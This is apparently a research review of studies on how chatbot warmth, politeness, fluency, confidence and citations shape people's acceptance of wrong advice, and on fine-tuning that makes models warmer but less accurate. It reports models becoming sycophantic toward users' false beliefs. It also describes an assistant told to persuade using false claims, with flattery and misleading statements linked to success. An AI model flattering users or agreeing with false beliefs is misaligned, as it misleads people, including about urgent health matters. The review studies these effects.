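The researchers estimated how warmth changed the odds that a person would agree with the chatbot or choose the correct answer. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means warmth made the outcome more likely.

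| Outcome | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 0.72 | 2.1 | .030 |
| Agreeing with a correct answer | 0.66 | 1.9 | .057 |
| Agreeing with any answer | 0.47 | 1.6 | .077 |
| Choosing correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 | .347 |
| Choosing correctly overall | 0.18 | 1.2 | .225 |

Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. Someone with a 40% chance of agreeing with the neutral version would have about a 58% chance of agreeing with the warm one. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from about 1.1 to 3.9.

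### A special weakness for errors, or a general readiness to agree?

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth matters most when a chatbot is wrong, because it had a statistically significant effect on agreement with wrong answers but not with correct ones. They suggest that people who find conflicting information elsewhere become uncertain, and that a friendly tone then makes them more likely to agree with the chatbot.

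The estimates don't support that distinction. They are 0.72 and 0.66, each with a standard error of about a third of a point, so the difference of 0.06 could easily be chance, even though one p-value falls just below the usual threshold of .05 and the other just above it. To show that warmth has a special effect on wrong answers, the researchers would have had to test whether its effect depended on correctness. They didn't, and with estimates this close, such a test would almost certainly have found no difference.

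The results look more like a general increase in people's willingness to accept answers, whether correct or wrong. If warmth raises the log-odds of accepting correct and wrong answers by the same amount, sensitivity (d') hardly changes and only response bias (c) falls. In the worked example, the warm tone raised both by almost the same amount, roughly doubling the odds of accepting either kind of answer.

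A warm tone that makes people more likely to accept any advice is safer than one that makes them more likely to accept only wrong advice, if the chatbot is usually right. But people can't avoid the problem just by being careful when something seems off, because the tone also affects them when everything seems fine.

The evidence that warmth affects agreement is fairly weak. When the researchers analysed all the answers together, the effect of warmth was not statistically significant (p = .077). They also controlled for several things they measured after people had seen the chatbot, such as trust in chatbots and how hard each question seemed for a chatbot to answer. If warmth works partly by raising trust, controlling for trust would hide some of its effect. Controlling for such measures can also distort an estimate in less predictable ways.

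### Why accuracy did not fall

People's own accuracy didn't change significantly, although agreeing with more wrong answers might be expected to lower it. This is partly because half of the chatbot's answers were correct, so extra agreement with those would offset extra agreement with the wrong ones. Each question also had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. Switching from that answer to the chatbot's would increase agreement without reducing accuracy. The same could happen in medicine. A patient who wrongly blames a swollen calf on new shoes, and then accepts a chatbot's wrong diagnosis of muscle strain, is in no more danger than before.

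Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking was mostly a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. The estimates were imprecise, so warmth may have had some effect, but nothing in the results suggests that it led many people to skip checking.

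When the researchers asked people how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its warmth. Four of them saw the warmth as a reason to distrust the chatbot, including one who called the chatbot "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The researchers believe that warmth influenced people without their noticing. This is possible, but people often leave things out of short written answers, so the fact that few mentioned warmth is not much evidence either way.

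The neutral chatbot was also fairly friendly, which narrowed the difference in tone. People rated its warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm chatbot. The warm chatbot was effusive, and its "Amazing question!" also praised the user, so flattery may have had effects of its own. The topic was tigers and nobody was worried, so the chatbot had no reason to offer comfort. Sympathy for a frightened patient could have a stronger effect, or it could seem more fake.

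### Polite wording and better error detection

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found nearly the opposite. They gave 196 students at a public university and the US Military Academy a quiz of 30 hard questions on subjects such as physics and history. A neutral chatbot helped 68 of them, a polite one helped 52, and 76 had no chatbot. The chatbot was scripted to answer nine of the questions with a plausible but invented answer that matched one of the options.

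Students scored 39% without help, 68% with the neutral chatbot and 69% with the polite one. But those with the polite chatbot chose its invented answers less often, and the researchers used signal detection theory to find out why. Their data didn't fit the bell curves that the usual measures assume, so they reported A′ and B″ instead. A′ measures sensitivity, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. B″ measures response bias, from −1 for someone very ready to accept answers to +1 for someone very reluctant.

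| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (A′) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Response bias (B″) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Trust in the chatbot (10-point scale) | 6.03 | 5.69 |
| Mental effort | 3.75 | 4.71 |

Students with the polite chatbot were more cautious about accepting any answer, and very slightly better at telling correct answers from invented ones. Both differences were statistically significant, though the shift towards caution was more noticeable. The researchers found the same pattern with d' and the conventional measure of bias. Trust ratings did not differ significantly.

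Students also found the quiz more mentally demanding with the polite chatbot. Pak and colleagues suggest that the polite wording held the students' attention and made them read more carefully. They acknowledge that novelty could explain this, because people may have expected a chatbot to sound neutral.

The wording of the polite answers supports the idea that politeness attracted attention, but perhaps not because it was pleasant. The researchers had a chatbot add politeness markers, which are phrases that soften what someone says. In their printed example, they also asked for less conversational text, "more like an encyclopedia entry". The correct answer about the architect of Hearst Castle then began "With respect, Julia Morgan", which sounds more formal than friendly. The polite version of the invented answer, which credited a fictional Italian architect, ended by saying that the subject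 "warrants polite further inquiry", a phrase that could make a student suspicious by itself.

This wording didn't acknowledge any feelings, so we can learn little about empathy from the experiment. The experiment may also have made students unusually alert. Before answering each question, they rated the chatbot's expertise, the quality of its reply and their trust in it. Afterwards they saw whether they had answered correctly, so they could soon learn that the chatbot made mistakes. Patients rarely get such prompt feedback, and by the time they learn that a chatbot was wrong about a blood clot, it may be too late to be more careful.

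Earlier research on polite machines is also inconsistent. According to Pak and colleagues, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) tested polite and rude automation in a flight simulator. People trusted polite but unreliable automation about as much as rude but reliable automation, and performed about as well with it. This suggests that politeness can make up for poor reliability, which would be worrying in a health chatbot. But much of the effect may have come from rudeness lowering trust and performance, and later studies had mixed results. In Guyton and colleagues (2023), less polite automation improved performance when it gave more advanced kinds of help.

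### When warmth makes an argument less persuasive

Warmth can even weaken an AI system's influence on what people believe. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a second experiment by the team behind *The Decision to Verify*. The team asked 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. People decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

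The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, in either a neutral or a warm style. In the warm style, it praised people's questions and added emojis. For half of the participants, it also related its arguments to their job, studies or hobbies. About 100 people used each of the four resulting versions.

The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. People's confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less when warmth alone was added (β = −.150, p = .031). Tailoring the explanation to people's backgrounds alone had a similar effect. But an assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the plain, neutral one.

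Neither style had a detectable effect on decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, so its arguments evidently changed many minds. The estimated effect of warmth on the final decision was close to zero (β = −.042, p = .607), and warmth had no significant effect on trust.

The researchers suggest that a neutral assistant may have seemed more competent, or that praise made the warm one look as if it was trying to sell something, but they didn't test either explanation. The warm answers were also easier to read, and the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for length and readability. They point out that this adjustment can't separate tone from length and readability, because making the answers warm changed both.

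In the flood barrier experiment, an AI system disagreed with experts, much as a chatbot may contradict someone's doctor. But the experiment didn't define either side as correct, so people who changed their minds were not accepting wrong advice. The decision also had no consequences for them, and nobody's feelings were involved. The experiment is evidence against the idea that friendly wording always makes people more compliant, but it can't show whether warmth makes errors harder to reject.

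*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, also found no significant overall effect. The 108 participants judged four moral dilemmas, such as whether an accountant should report her boss, then read a chatbot's advice and could revise their judgement. On average, they moved 26% of the way towards the advice with a warm chatbot and 19% with a neutral one. However, they didn't perceive the warm chatbot as any warmer, so the study hardly tests warmth. In an exploratory analysis, people who were unsure of their first judgement did follow the warm chatbot more. Patients with a worrying symptom are often unsure too, so this finding is worth testing properly.

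According to Yazan and colleagues, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse. This shows that trust can rise while quality falls. The study is sometimes cited as evidence that a warm manner can hide bad advice, but extroversion is not the same as warmth, and the advisers differed in the quality of their guidance as well as their manner. We would need to see how people respond to the same bad advice from a less extroverted adviser to know whether the personality made it harder to reject.

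### The experiment that Sorin and Klang propose

In October 2026, Sorin and Klang described an experiment that could answer this question. Researchers would give people correct and wrong clinical advice, each in a neutral and an empathic version with the same clinical content. People would make a judgement before and after seeing the advice. The researchers would then measure how accurate the final decisions were, how often people accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice, and how well they understood the advice.

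With the swollen calf, for example, people would say whether they would go to hospital, read a correct or a wrong reply with or without the kind lines, and then answer again. This would help separate the two explanations that Sorin and Klang consider. If the kind lines helped people understand the replies, more people should accept the correct reply and more should reject the wrong one. If the kind lines only persuaded them, more people should accept the reply whether it was correct or wrong.

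The invented figures below show how the results would differ. They start from the neutral tone in the worked example.

| Possible effect of an empathic tone | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Sensitivity (d') | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Better understanding | 68% | 32% | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Persuasion | 75% | 57% | 0.50 | −0.43 |
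| Better understanding and persuasion | 82% | 48% | 0.97 | −0.43 |
| Less careful checking | 60% | 55% | 0.13 | −0.19 |

A warm tone could easily improve understanding and persuade at the same time. Better understanding would lower acceptance of wrong advice while persuasion would raise it, so acceptance might rise only a little or not at all. A researcher who looked only at wrong advice could then conclude that the tone was harmless, but the changes in d' and c would still show both effects. The last row resembles the result for the friendly chatbot in Rajasthan, where health workers accepted far more wrong advice but hardly any more correct advice.

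However, understanding advice doesn't always reveal that it is wrong. Someone can understand a chatbot's recommendation to massage a swollen calf without knowing that this is dangerous, and a clearer explanation might make the advice more convincing. Acceptance of both right and wrong advice would then rise, as it would with persuasion, even though the person had understood more. Sorin and Klang are mainly concerned with clinicians, who can often check advice against their own knowledge. With patients, it would be harder to distinguish better understanding from persuasion.

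Researchers could test understanding directly by asking people what the chatbot had recommended, why, and which symptoms should send them to hospital. If the empathic version raised acceptance of both correct and wrong advice without improving these answers, persuasion would be a better explanation than improved understanding. Researchers could also include errors that a careful layperson could catch, such as a reply that lists calf swelling as a warning sign and then tells the reader to ignore it. Better understanding should make people reject these errors more often, even if it can't help them spot errors that require medical training to recognize.

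Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. By a standard calculation, about 130 decisions about wrong advice with each tone would usually be enough to detect the rise from 40% to 57% in the persuasion row. Detecting the fall from 40% to 32% in the better understanding row would take about 560 with each tone. These figures assume that each decision comes from a different person, and researchers would need more decisions if each person made several. *The Decision to Verify* had 597 decisions about wrong answers in total, from 199 people, so it could have missed an improvement of 8 percentage points.

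## How fluent, complete and confident wording affects trust in wrong advice

An answer can be convincing without being kind. The neutral reply about the swollen calf offers no sympathy, but it is easy to read, covers the cause, the treatment and when to see a doctor, and expresses hardly any doubt. If those qualities persuade readers on their own, people would still accept a lot of wrong advice from a chatbot that never used a kind word.

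### Cues that stand in for accuracy

Readers who can't judge the medical content of advice have to rely on other cues. Ease of reading is an obvious one, because people who understand a subject can usually explain it clearly. Length suggests effort, and completeness suggests that the writer considered alternatives. Confident phrasing suggests knowledge, since most people hedge when they are guessing. A citation suggests that somebody has checked the claim, or at least that the reader could.

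Readers can sensibly use clear, thorough and confident wording as a rough guide to whether a human writer is right. It is a less reliable guide for a language model, which can write this way almost as easily when it is wrong as when it is right. Such wording, like kindness in every answer, can then make readers more likely to accept advice without helping them tell whether it is correct.

The cues often occur together and with warmth, since kind sentences make an answer longer, but they are distinct. For example, "Go to hospital today, because this could be a blood clot" is short, cold and confident, yet it contains the one thing the person with the sore calf needs to know, which a long, friendly answer can leave out.

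### GPT-3's answers to patients' questions

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could tell accurate AI medical answers from inaccurate ones. Their paper, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, appeared in NEJM AI after a 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. The researchers took 150 questions that doctors had answered on HealthTap, a telemedicine website, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer them too. Based on accuracy ratings from four physicians, they classed 56% of GPT-3's answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

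They then ran three experiments with 100 people each, using 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. Each person read ten questions with one answer each. In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, about what chance would give, and felt about as sure of their wrong guesses as of their right ones.

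In the second experiment, people imagined being the patient and rated the answers without knowing who had written them. The table shows the results for the 96 people who passed the screening. Validity was a yes-or-no question, and all other ratings run from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
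| Found it trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rated the high-accuracy answers significantly more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' on all three measures, but not significantly. People's willingness to follow the answers didn't differ significantly among the three kinds.

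The comparison between the two groups of GPT-3 answers is more informative about overtrust than the comparison with doctors. If we treat 95% and 87% as the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice, d' is about 0.5 and c is about −1.4. These values suggest that readers could only slightly distinguish correct from wrong answers and were ready to accept nearly all of them, so they overtrusted the low-accuracy answers. The calculation is rough because the two groups answered different questions and calling an answer valid is not the same as acting on it.

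In the third experiment, the researchers told people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by an AI. The "doctor" label made high-accuracy GPT-3 answers seem more trustworthy, but had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones.

### How inaccurate were the low-accuracy answers?

An answer could be labeled "low-accuracy" even if no physician called it wrong. Four physicians each judged whether an answer was accurate, with "yes" earning 3 points, "maybe" 2 and "no" 1. Answers with 9 points or fewer out of 12 counted as low-accuracy, so an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" got the label.

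The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which may have made them stricter. Shekar and colleagues tested for this bias by having physicians rate both GPT-3's and doctors' answers. Three physicians who knew who had written each answer rated GPT-3's as significantly less accurate. Six others who didn't know found no significant difference. Some answers in the low-accuracy group may therefore have been more accurate than the physicians rated them, in which case people overtrusted them less than the paper's title implies.

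The doctors' answers also set a low standard for comparison. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors tend to contribute to such forums voluntarily, so they were probably trying to be useful rather than to write the best possible answer. Some of the answers Shekar and colleagues printed are hard to follow, with typing errors and unfinished sentences. This weakens the claim that people trust inaccurate AI advice as much as a doctor's, but it doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-3's better and worse answers.

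### Why the experiments can't identify the cause

Shekar and colleagues didn't vary the wording of any answer, so they can't show which feature made GPT-3's answers convincing. But their computer comparison of the texts makes some explanations less likely. The low-accuracy answers averaged 40 words and the doctors' 47, so length can't explain GPT-3's high ratings. The texts also didn't differ significantly in how positive their language was or in a standard readability score based on word and sentence length.

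Warmth is also unlikely to explain the overtrust. Most of the GPT-3 answers in the paper are dry and factual, and in one pair of doctor and GPT-3 answers, the only kind words are the doctor's "Wish you well soon". GPT-3 was not a chatbot trained to sound friendly. If people overtrusted its answers without that warmth, removing the warmth from a modern chatbot would probably not be enough to prevent overtrust.

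Clarity is a more plausible explanation. People said they understood even the low-accuracy answers better than the doctors' answers (4.48 against 3.97), although the readability scores were similar. Readability formulas count syllables and words per sentence, so they can't detect a muddled explanation. But completeness went up along with clarity, and a halo effect could have raised both. To find out which mattered, researchers would have to vary the clarity and completeness of the same wrong advice separately.

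### People who caught most of the errors

Denecke and Gabarron's results were much more reassuring. The 115 people who judged their 15 chatbot replies trusted wrong advice about 2 points less than correct advice on a seven-point scale. On average, 75% of people agreed that a correct reply was accurate, and 23% agreed that a wrong one was. These rates give a d' of about 1.4 and a c close to zero, compared with 0.5 and −1.4 for Shekar and colleagues' readers. Part of the gap could arise because Denecke and Gabarron let people choose "neutral", but d' is still about 1.3 if we count every neutral response as acceptance.

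Confident or tentative wording made little difference. The table averages people's ratings for each kind of reply, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Number of replies | "Sounds confident" | "I would follow the advice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident wording | 5 | 5.39 | 5.10 |
| Correct, tentative wording | 5 | 5.33 | 5.16 |
| Wrong, confident wording | 3 | 4.01 | 2.62 |
| Wrong, tentative wording | 2 | 4.10 | 3.73 |

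People in the study barely noticed the difference in tone. They thought correct replies sounded confident and wrong ones less so, however they were worded. They may have been rating how much they agreed with a reply. If so, the study provides little evidence of how a noticeably confident tone would affect people.

People were also more willing to follow wrong advice when the wording was tentative. This may have nothing to do with tone, because the tentative replies contained different mistakes. One tentative reply to a person with a headache and disturbed vision included "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", and 36% of people thought this mild, plausible claim was accurate, the highest share for any wrong reply. The confident reply that called heartburn "never dangerous" convinced only 11%.

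Disclaimers such as "This advice is not a substitute for professional medical opinion" had no consistent effect either. Between 50% and 89% of people said they would seek a second opinion after a reply with a disclaimer, and between 41% and 88% after a reply without one. The wording of the disclaimers varied, and only one of the five wrong replies had one, so the results can't show whether a disclaimer protects people when the advice is wrong, which is its main purpose.

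The study has other weaknesses, most of which Denecke and Gabarron acknowledge. An AI tool wrote the replies, and the researchers classified them as accurate or inaccurate without a clinician's review. They didn't test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimers, so the effects are hard to separate. Their statistical model also didn't account for differences between individual replies. Its 95% confidence interval for the effect of accuracy on trust, 1.9 to 2.1 points, is far too narrow for a result that depends on five wrong replies.

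### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely reason is that some errors are much easier to spot than others. Many people know that chest pain or a high fever in a child can be serious, so they have grounds to doubt a chatbot that dismisses these symptoms. The questions in Shekar and colleagues' study were often more specialized. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help, "but this is not guaranteed". Someone who has never heard of the condition has no basis for doubting this answer, and its closing caution makes it look responsible.

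Denecke and Gabarron's participants also had help that patients don't get. Each participant saw three replies to each health problem, two correct and one wrong, in the same order as everyone else. If that order followed the numbering of the scenarios, a correct reply came just before each wrong one. A person who has just read that chest pain could be a heart attack can more easily notice when the next reply plays it down.

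The results also depend on how the researchers defined wrong advice. Denecke and Gabarron asked for inaccurate replies, some of which were crude, while Shekar and colleagues' low-accuracy group included answers that physicians merely had doubts about. People would probably reject crude errors more often than doubtful answers.

Current chatbots' errors are probably closer to those in Shekar and colleagues' study, because a good model rarely makes crude errors. It is more likely to omit a warning or misjudge urgency in an otherwise sound answer. If so, people's success at catching obvious errors is not very reassuring.

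### Longer explanations and confident phrasing

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the wording of answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o gave to trivia and academic questions, not health questions. In the main test of wording, 179 people each read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. The researchers had the models write answers with a long explanation, a short one or none, and with wording that was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, in every combination.

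People gave higher probabilities when the model's wording expressed certainty and when its explanations were long rather than short. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People were even less confident when they were given no explanation.

The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The longer text therefore raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy.

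The phrases tested were very different, which may explain why the effect of confident phrasing seems to conflict with Denecke and Gabarron's result. "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" explicitly described the model's own confidence at the start of the answer, while a "probably" in the middle of a sentence is easy to miss. People apparently respond to expressions of doubt when they notice them, which is why some researchers want chatbots to express more uncertainty.

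Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimated how often the models were right, but this result depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who expected a chatbot to do as well as usual would therefore have overestimated its accuracy. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, because the same questions appeared with long and short explanations.

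When people had a choice of answers, they picked the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those same cases. Suspicion alone didn't help them, because they didn't know the subject well enough to find a better answer. A patient who doubts a chatbot's diagnosis has a similar problem, but can also ask a doctor.

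### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Unlike length, citations can be a good guide to accuracy. In Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, CORA's answers were correct 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who checked them found at least one supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. So it was reasonable for physicians to give weight to a supporting source.

Apparent support was associated with a rise in the adoption of correct advice, from 34% to 77%, and a fall in resistance to wrong advice, from 92% to 35%.

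A usually reliable cue can make the remaining errors harder to catch. About 7% of the answers with apparent support were wrong, and physicians had the least reason to doubt those. The citations weren't randomly assigned, though, so some of the difference may be due to the answers themselves.

Citations that don't support an answer may mislead patients more than physicians. The physicians in the study opened the sources and judged that only 61% of the individual citations supported the answer. Someone who only notices that an answer has links would count the other 39% as evidence too. We can't tell from a study of physicians how much the mere presence of a link sways patients.

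### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to stop trusting a bad adviser. In the most relevant of its four experiments, 420 students first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then received advice from an AI assistant on five of the questions. On the first four, the assistant always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with the others.

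About half of the students had a conversation with GPT-4.5, which was told to be as persuasive as possible and was allowed to make false claims. The rest saw a single line stating the supposedly correct answer. The researchers told some students the true answer after each question and left the others to form their own view. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to it.

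| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Single line, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Single line, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who received feedback learned to be wary of an assistant that kept getting things wrong, but the always-wrong assistant persuaded students without feedback 48% of the time. The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be chance, since those two groups had only 97 students in total, but there is no sign in the results that four wrong answers in a row made the assistant less persuasive.

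In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the consistently wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the consistently right one. Yet when they were unsure about a question, each assistant persuaded them about 90% of the time. They seem to have been somewhat suspicious of the wrong assistant, but not enough to reject its advice.

The comparison with the single line is good evidence that wording can make people accept errors. Both versions recommended the same wrong answer on the fifth question, but the conversation persuaded 42% of students overall and the single line persuaded 17%. A conversation includes explanations, replies to objections and a lot of rhetoric, so we can't say which part was responsible.

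Explanations also made the assistant more persuasive when it was right. On the first four questions, among students who disagreed with the assistant and received no feedback, the conversation persuaded 81% when the assistant was right and 48% when it was wrong. The single line persuaded 25% when the assistant was right and 32% when it was wrong. So conversation made students more willing to accept advice and, on these questions, better at telling good advice from bad.

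This result is more hopeful than Steyvers and colleagues', perhaps because the students had prior knowledge. When Jones and colleagues combined their experiments, they estimated that AI assistants were about 17 percentage points more successful when arguing for the truth than against it if the person had been 90% confident beforehand, but only 1 point more successful if the person had been 50% confident. People who already know something about a subject can use an explanation to find the mistake in it. Many people who ask a chatbot about a symptom have no firm opinion to start from, so an explanation may persuade them without helping them to check it.

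Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label 3,563 conversations and looked for tactics associated with successful persuasion. Flattery had the strongest association. When people had initially disagreed with the AI assistant, the odds that it changed their minds were about 1.5 times as high if it flattered them. Misleading statements had nearly as strong an association. Acknowledging the person's view, as in "I get why you'd think that, but…", was associated with failure, but not after the researchers accounted for the other tactics.

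These are correlations, and an assistant may compliment people because they have started to agree. The researchers tried to rule this out by looking only at the assistant's first message and controlling for how the person had opened the conversation. Flattery was then the only tactic that predicted success, with odds about 2.5 times as high. They still call for an experiment that assigns flattery at random. In Yazan and colleagues' flood barrier experiment, which randomly assigned a warm style that included praise, warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, so it is still unclear whether flattery itself persuades people.

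An assistant instructed to mislead is also a poor model of an ordinary health chatbot, which doesn't defend its mistakes so deliberately. Of the findings, the one about feedback probably applies best to ordinary chatbots, because people can't learn from errors they never discover, whatever caused them.

### Why health advice seldom brings prompt feedback

Jones and colleagues explain that people rarely get the kind of feedback their experiments provided, because it may arrive late, depend on many things besides the advice, or never come. All three problems apply to health. A person who follows wrong advice about blood pressure may feel well for years. If they then have a stroke, they can't know whether better advice would have prevented it. Someone who goes to hospital on a chatbot's advice and is told nothing is wrong may never find out whether the trip was a sensible precaution or unnecessary.

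Recovery can also be a misleading sign that advice was good, because many minor illnesses get better without treatment. Someone who takes a useless remedy for a cold will usually recover within a week or two, and may credit the chatbot that recommended it.

The swollen calf example shows how this could encourage overtrust. Suppose many people describe the same symptoms after a flight, and a chatbot tells all of them to rest and wait two weeks. This advice is unsafe for everyone, because nobody has ruled out a clot, but those who only have a strained muscle will recover and conclude that it was good. Only the people who have a clot will learn that the chatbot was wrong, possibly after they are admitted to intensive care.

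## Whether making a model warmer makes it less accurate

Experiments on readers can keep the advice the same and change only its tone. But a company that wants a friendlier chatbot has to retrain the model or give it new instructions, and either may also change the advice. If warmer models make more mistakes, their users will receive more wrong advice, in a tone that may make them more likely to accept it.

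*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) reported that warmth training raised error rates, including on medical questions. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, October 2026) replied that retraining can do similar damage without any added warmth.

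### How the researchers made five models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. The sample was spread evenly over factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and other uses. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 chatbot replies in the sample to sound like a close and supportive friend, without changing the facts. They compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so a few factual changes could have gone unnoticed.

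The researchers used the rewritten conversations for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on example answers that it learns to imitate. The five models were Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o ("8B" means 8 billion parameters). They compared each original model with a version trained on the warm conversations twice.

The retrained models' answers scored as warmer on an automatic measure of how much more likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues found that when people judged which of two answers was more empathetic, this measure agreed with them only 31% of the time. But Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate the answers, and the raters found the retrained models warmer too.

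Both versions of each model then answered the same questions: 500 on trivia, 500 on common misconceptions, 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 500 from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. To make the medical questions sound more like a chat, the researchers changed openings such as "A 15-year-old boy" to "My brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked each answer correct or incorrect.

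| Test | Rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

After accounting for differences between models and tests, making the models warmer raised their error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points. This is a substantial increase, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test.

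The average effect on an ordinary question is also smaller than the figure in most summaries. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeats that figure. Some models reached that range under some conditions.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026), a short summary by the same researchers, uses the example of the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models reject the claim, but a warm model might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". Someone with chest pain who believed this could delay calling an ambulance.

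### Sadness and false beliefs

People who ask about their health are often upset, so the researchers also added a sentence about the user's feelings to each question. When the sentence was sad, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the warm models had an error rate 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals, compared with 7.4 points higher when the question stood alone. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the 7.4-point gap, but it narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model.

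In another test, users added a wrong answer to their question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." This made both the warm and original models err more often, but the warm models' error rate was now 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth training makes models more sycophantic.

Sycophancy accounts for only part of the 11-point gap, because the warm models were already less accurate when users stated no belief. In the paper's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the gap between warm and original models was 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 with one. Stating a false belief therefore added about 3.4 points.

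The preprint also gives results for each model, averaged over the four tests. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm version's error rate was than the original's.

| Model | Question alone | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
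| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The effect of sadness came from the two Llama models and Qwen. The gap was smaller when the user was sad for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, the only commercial product in the study. So the average doesn't show that warm models generally do worst with sad users. Making GPT-4o warmer did still make it less accurate overall and more likely to agree with false beliefs.

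The error rates exclude most refusals, which could slightly distort the comparison on medical questions. The original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 medical prompts, while the warm version refused 50. If the original tended to refuse hard questions, it was scored on an easier set of questions than the warm version.

### Cold training and other controls

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style it is learning. Ibrahim and colleagues checked for this in several ways. The warm models did about as well as the originals on mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (MMLU), except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

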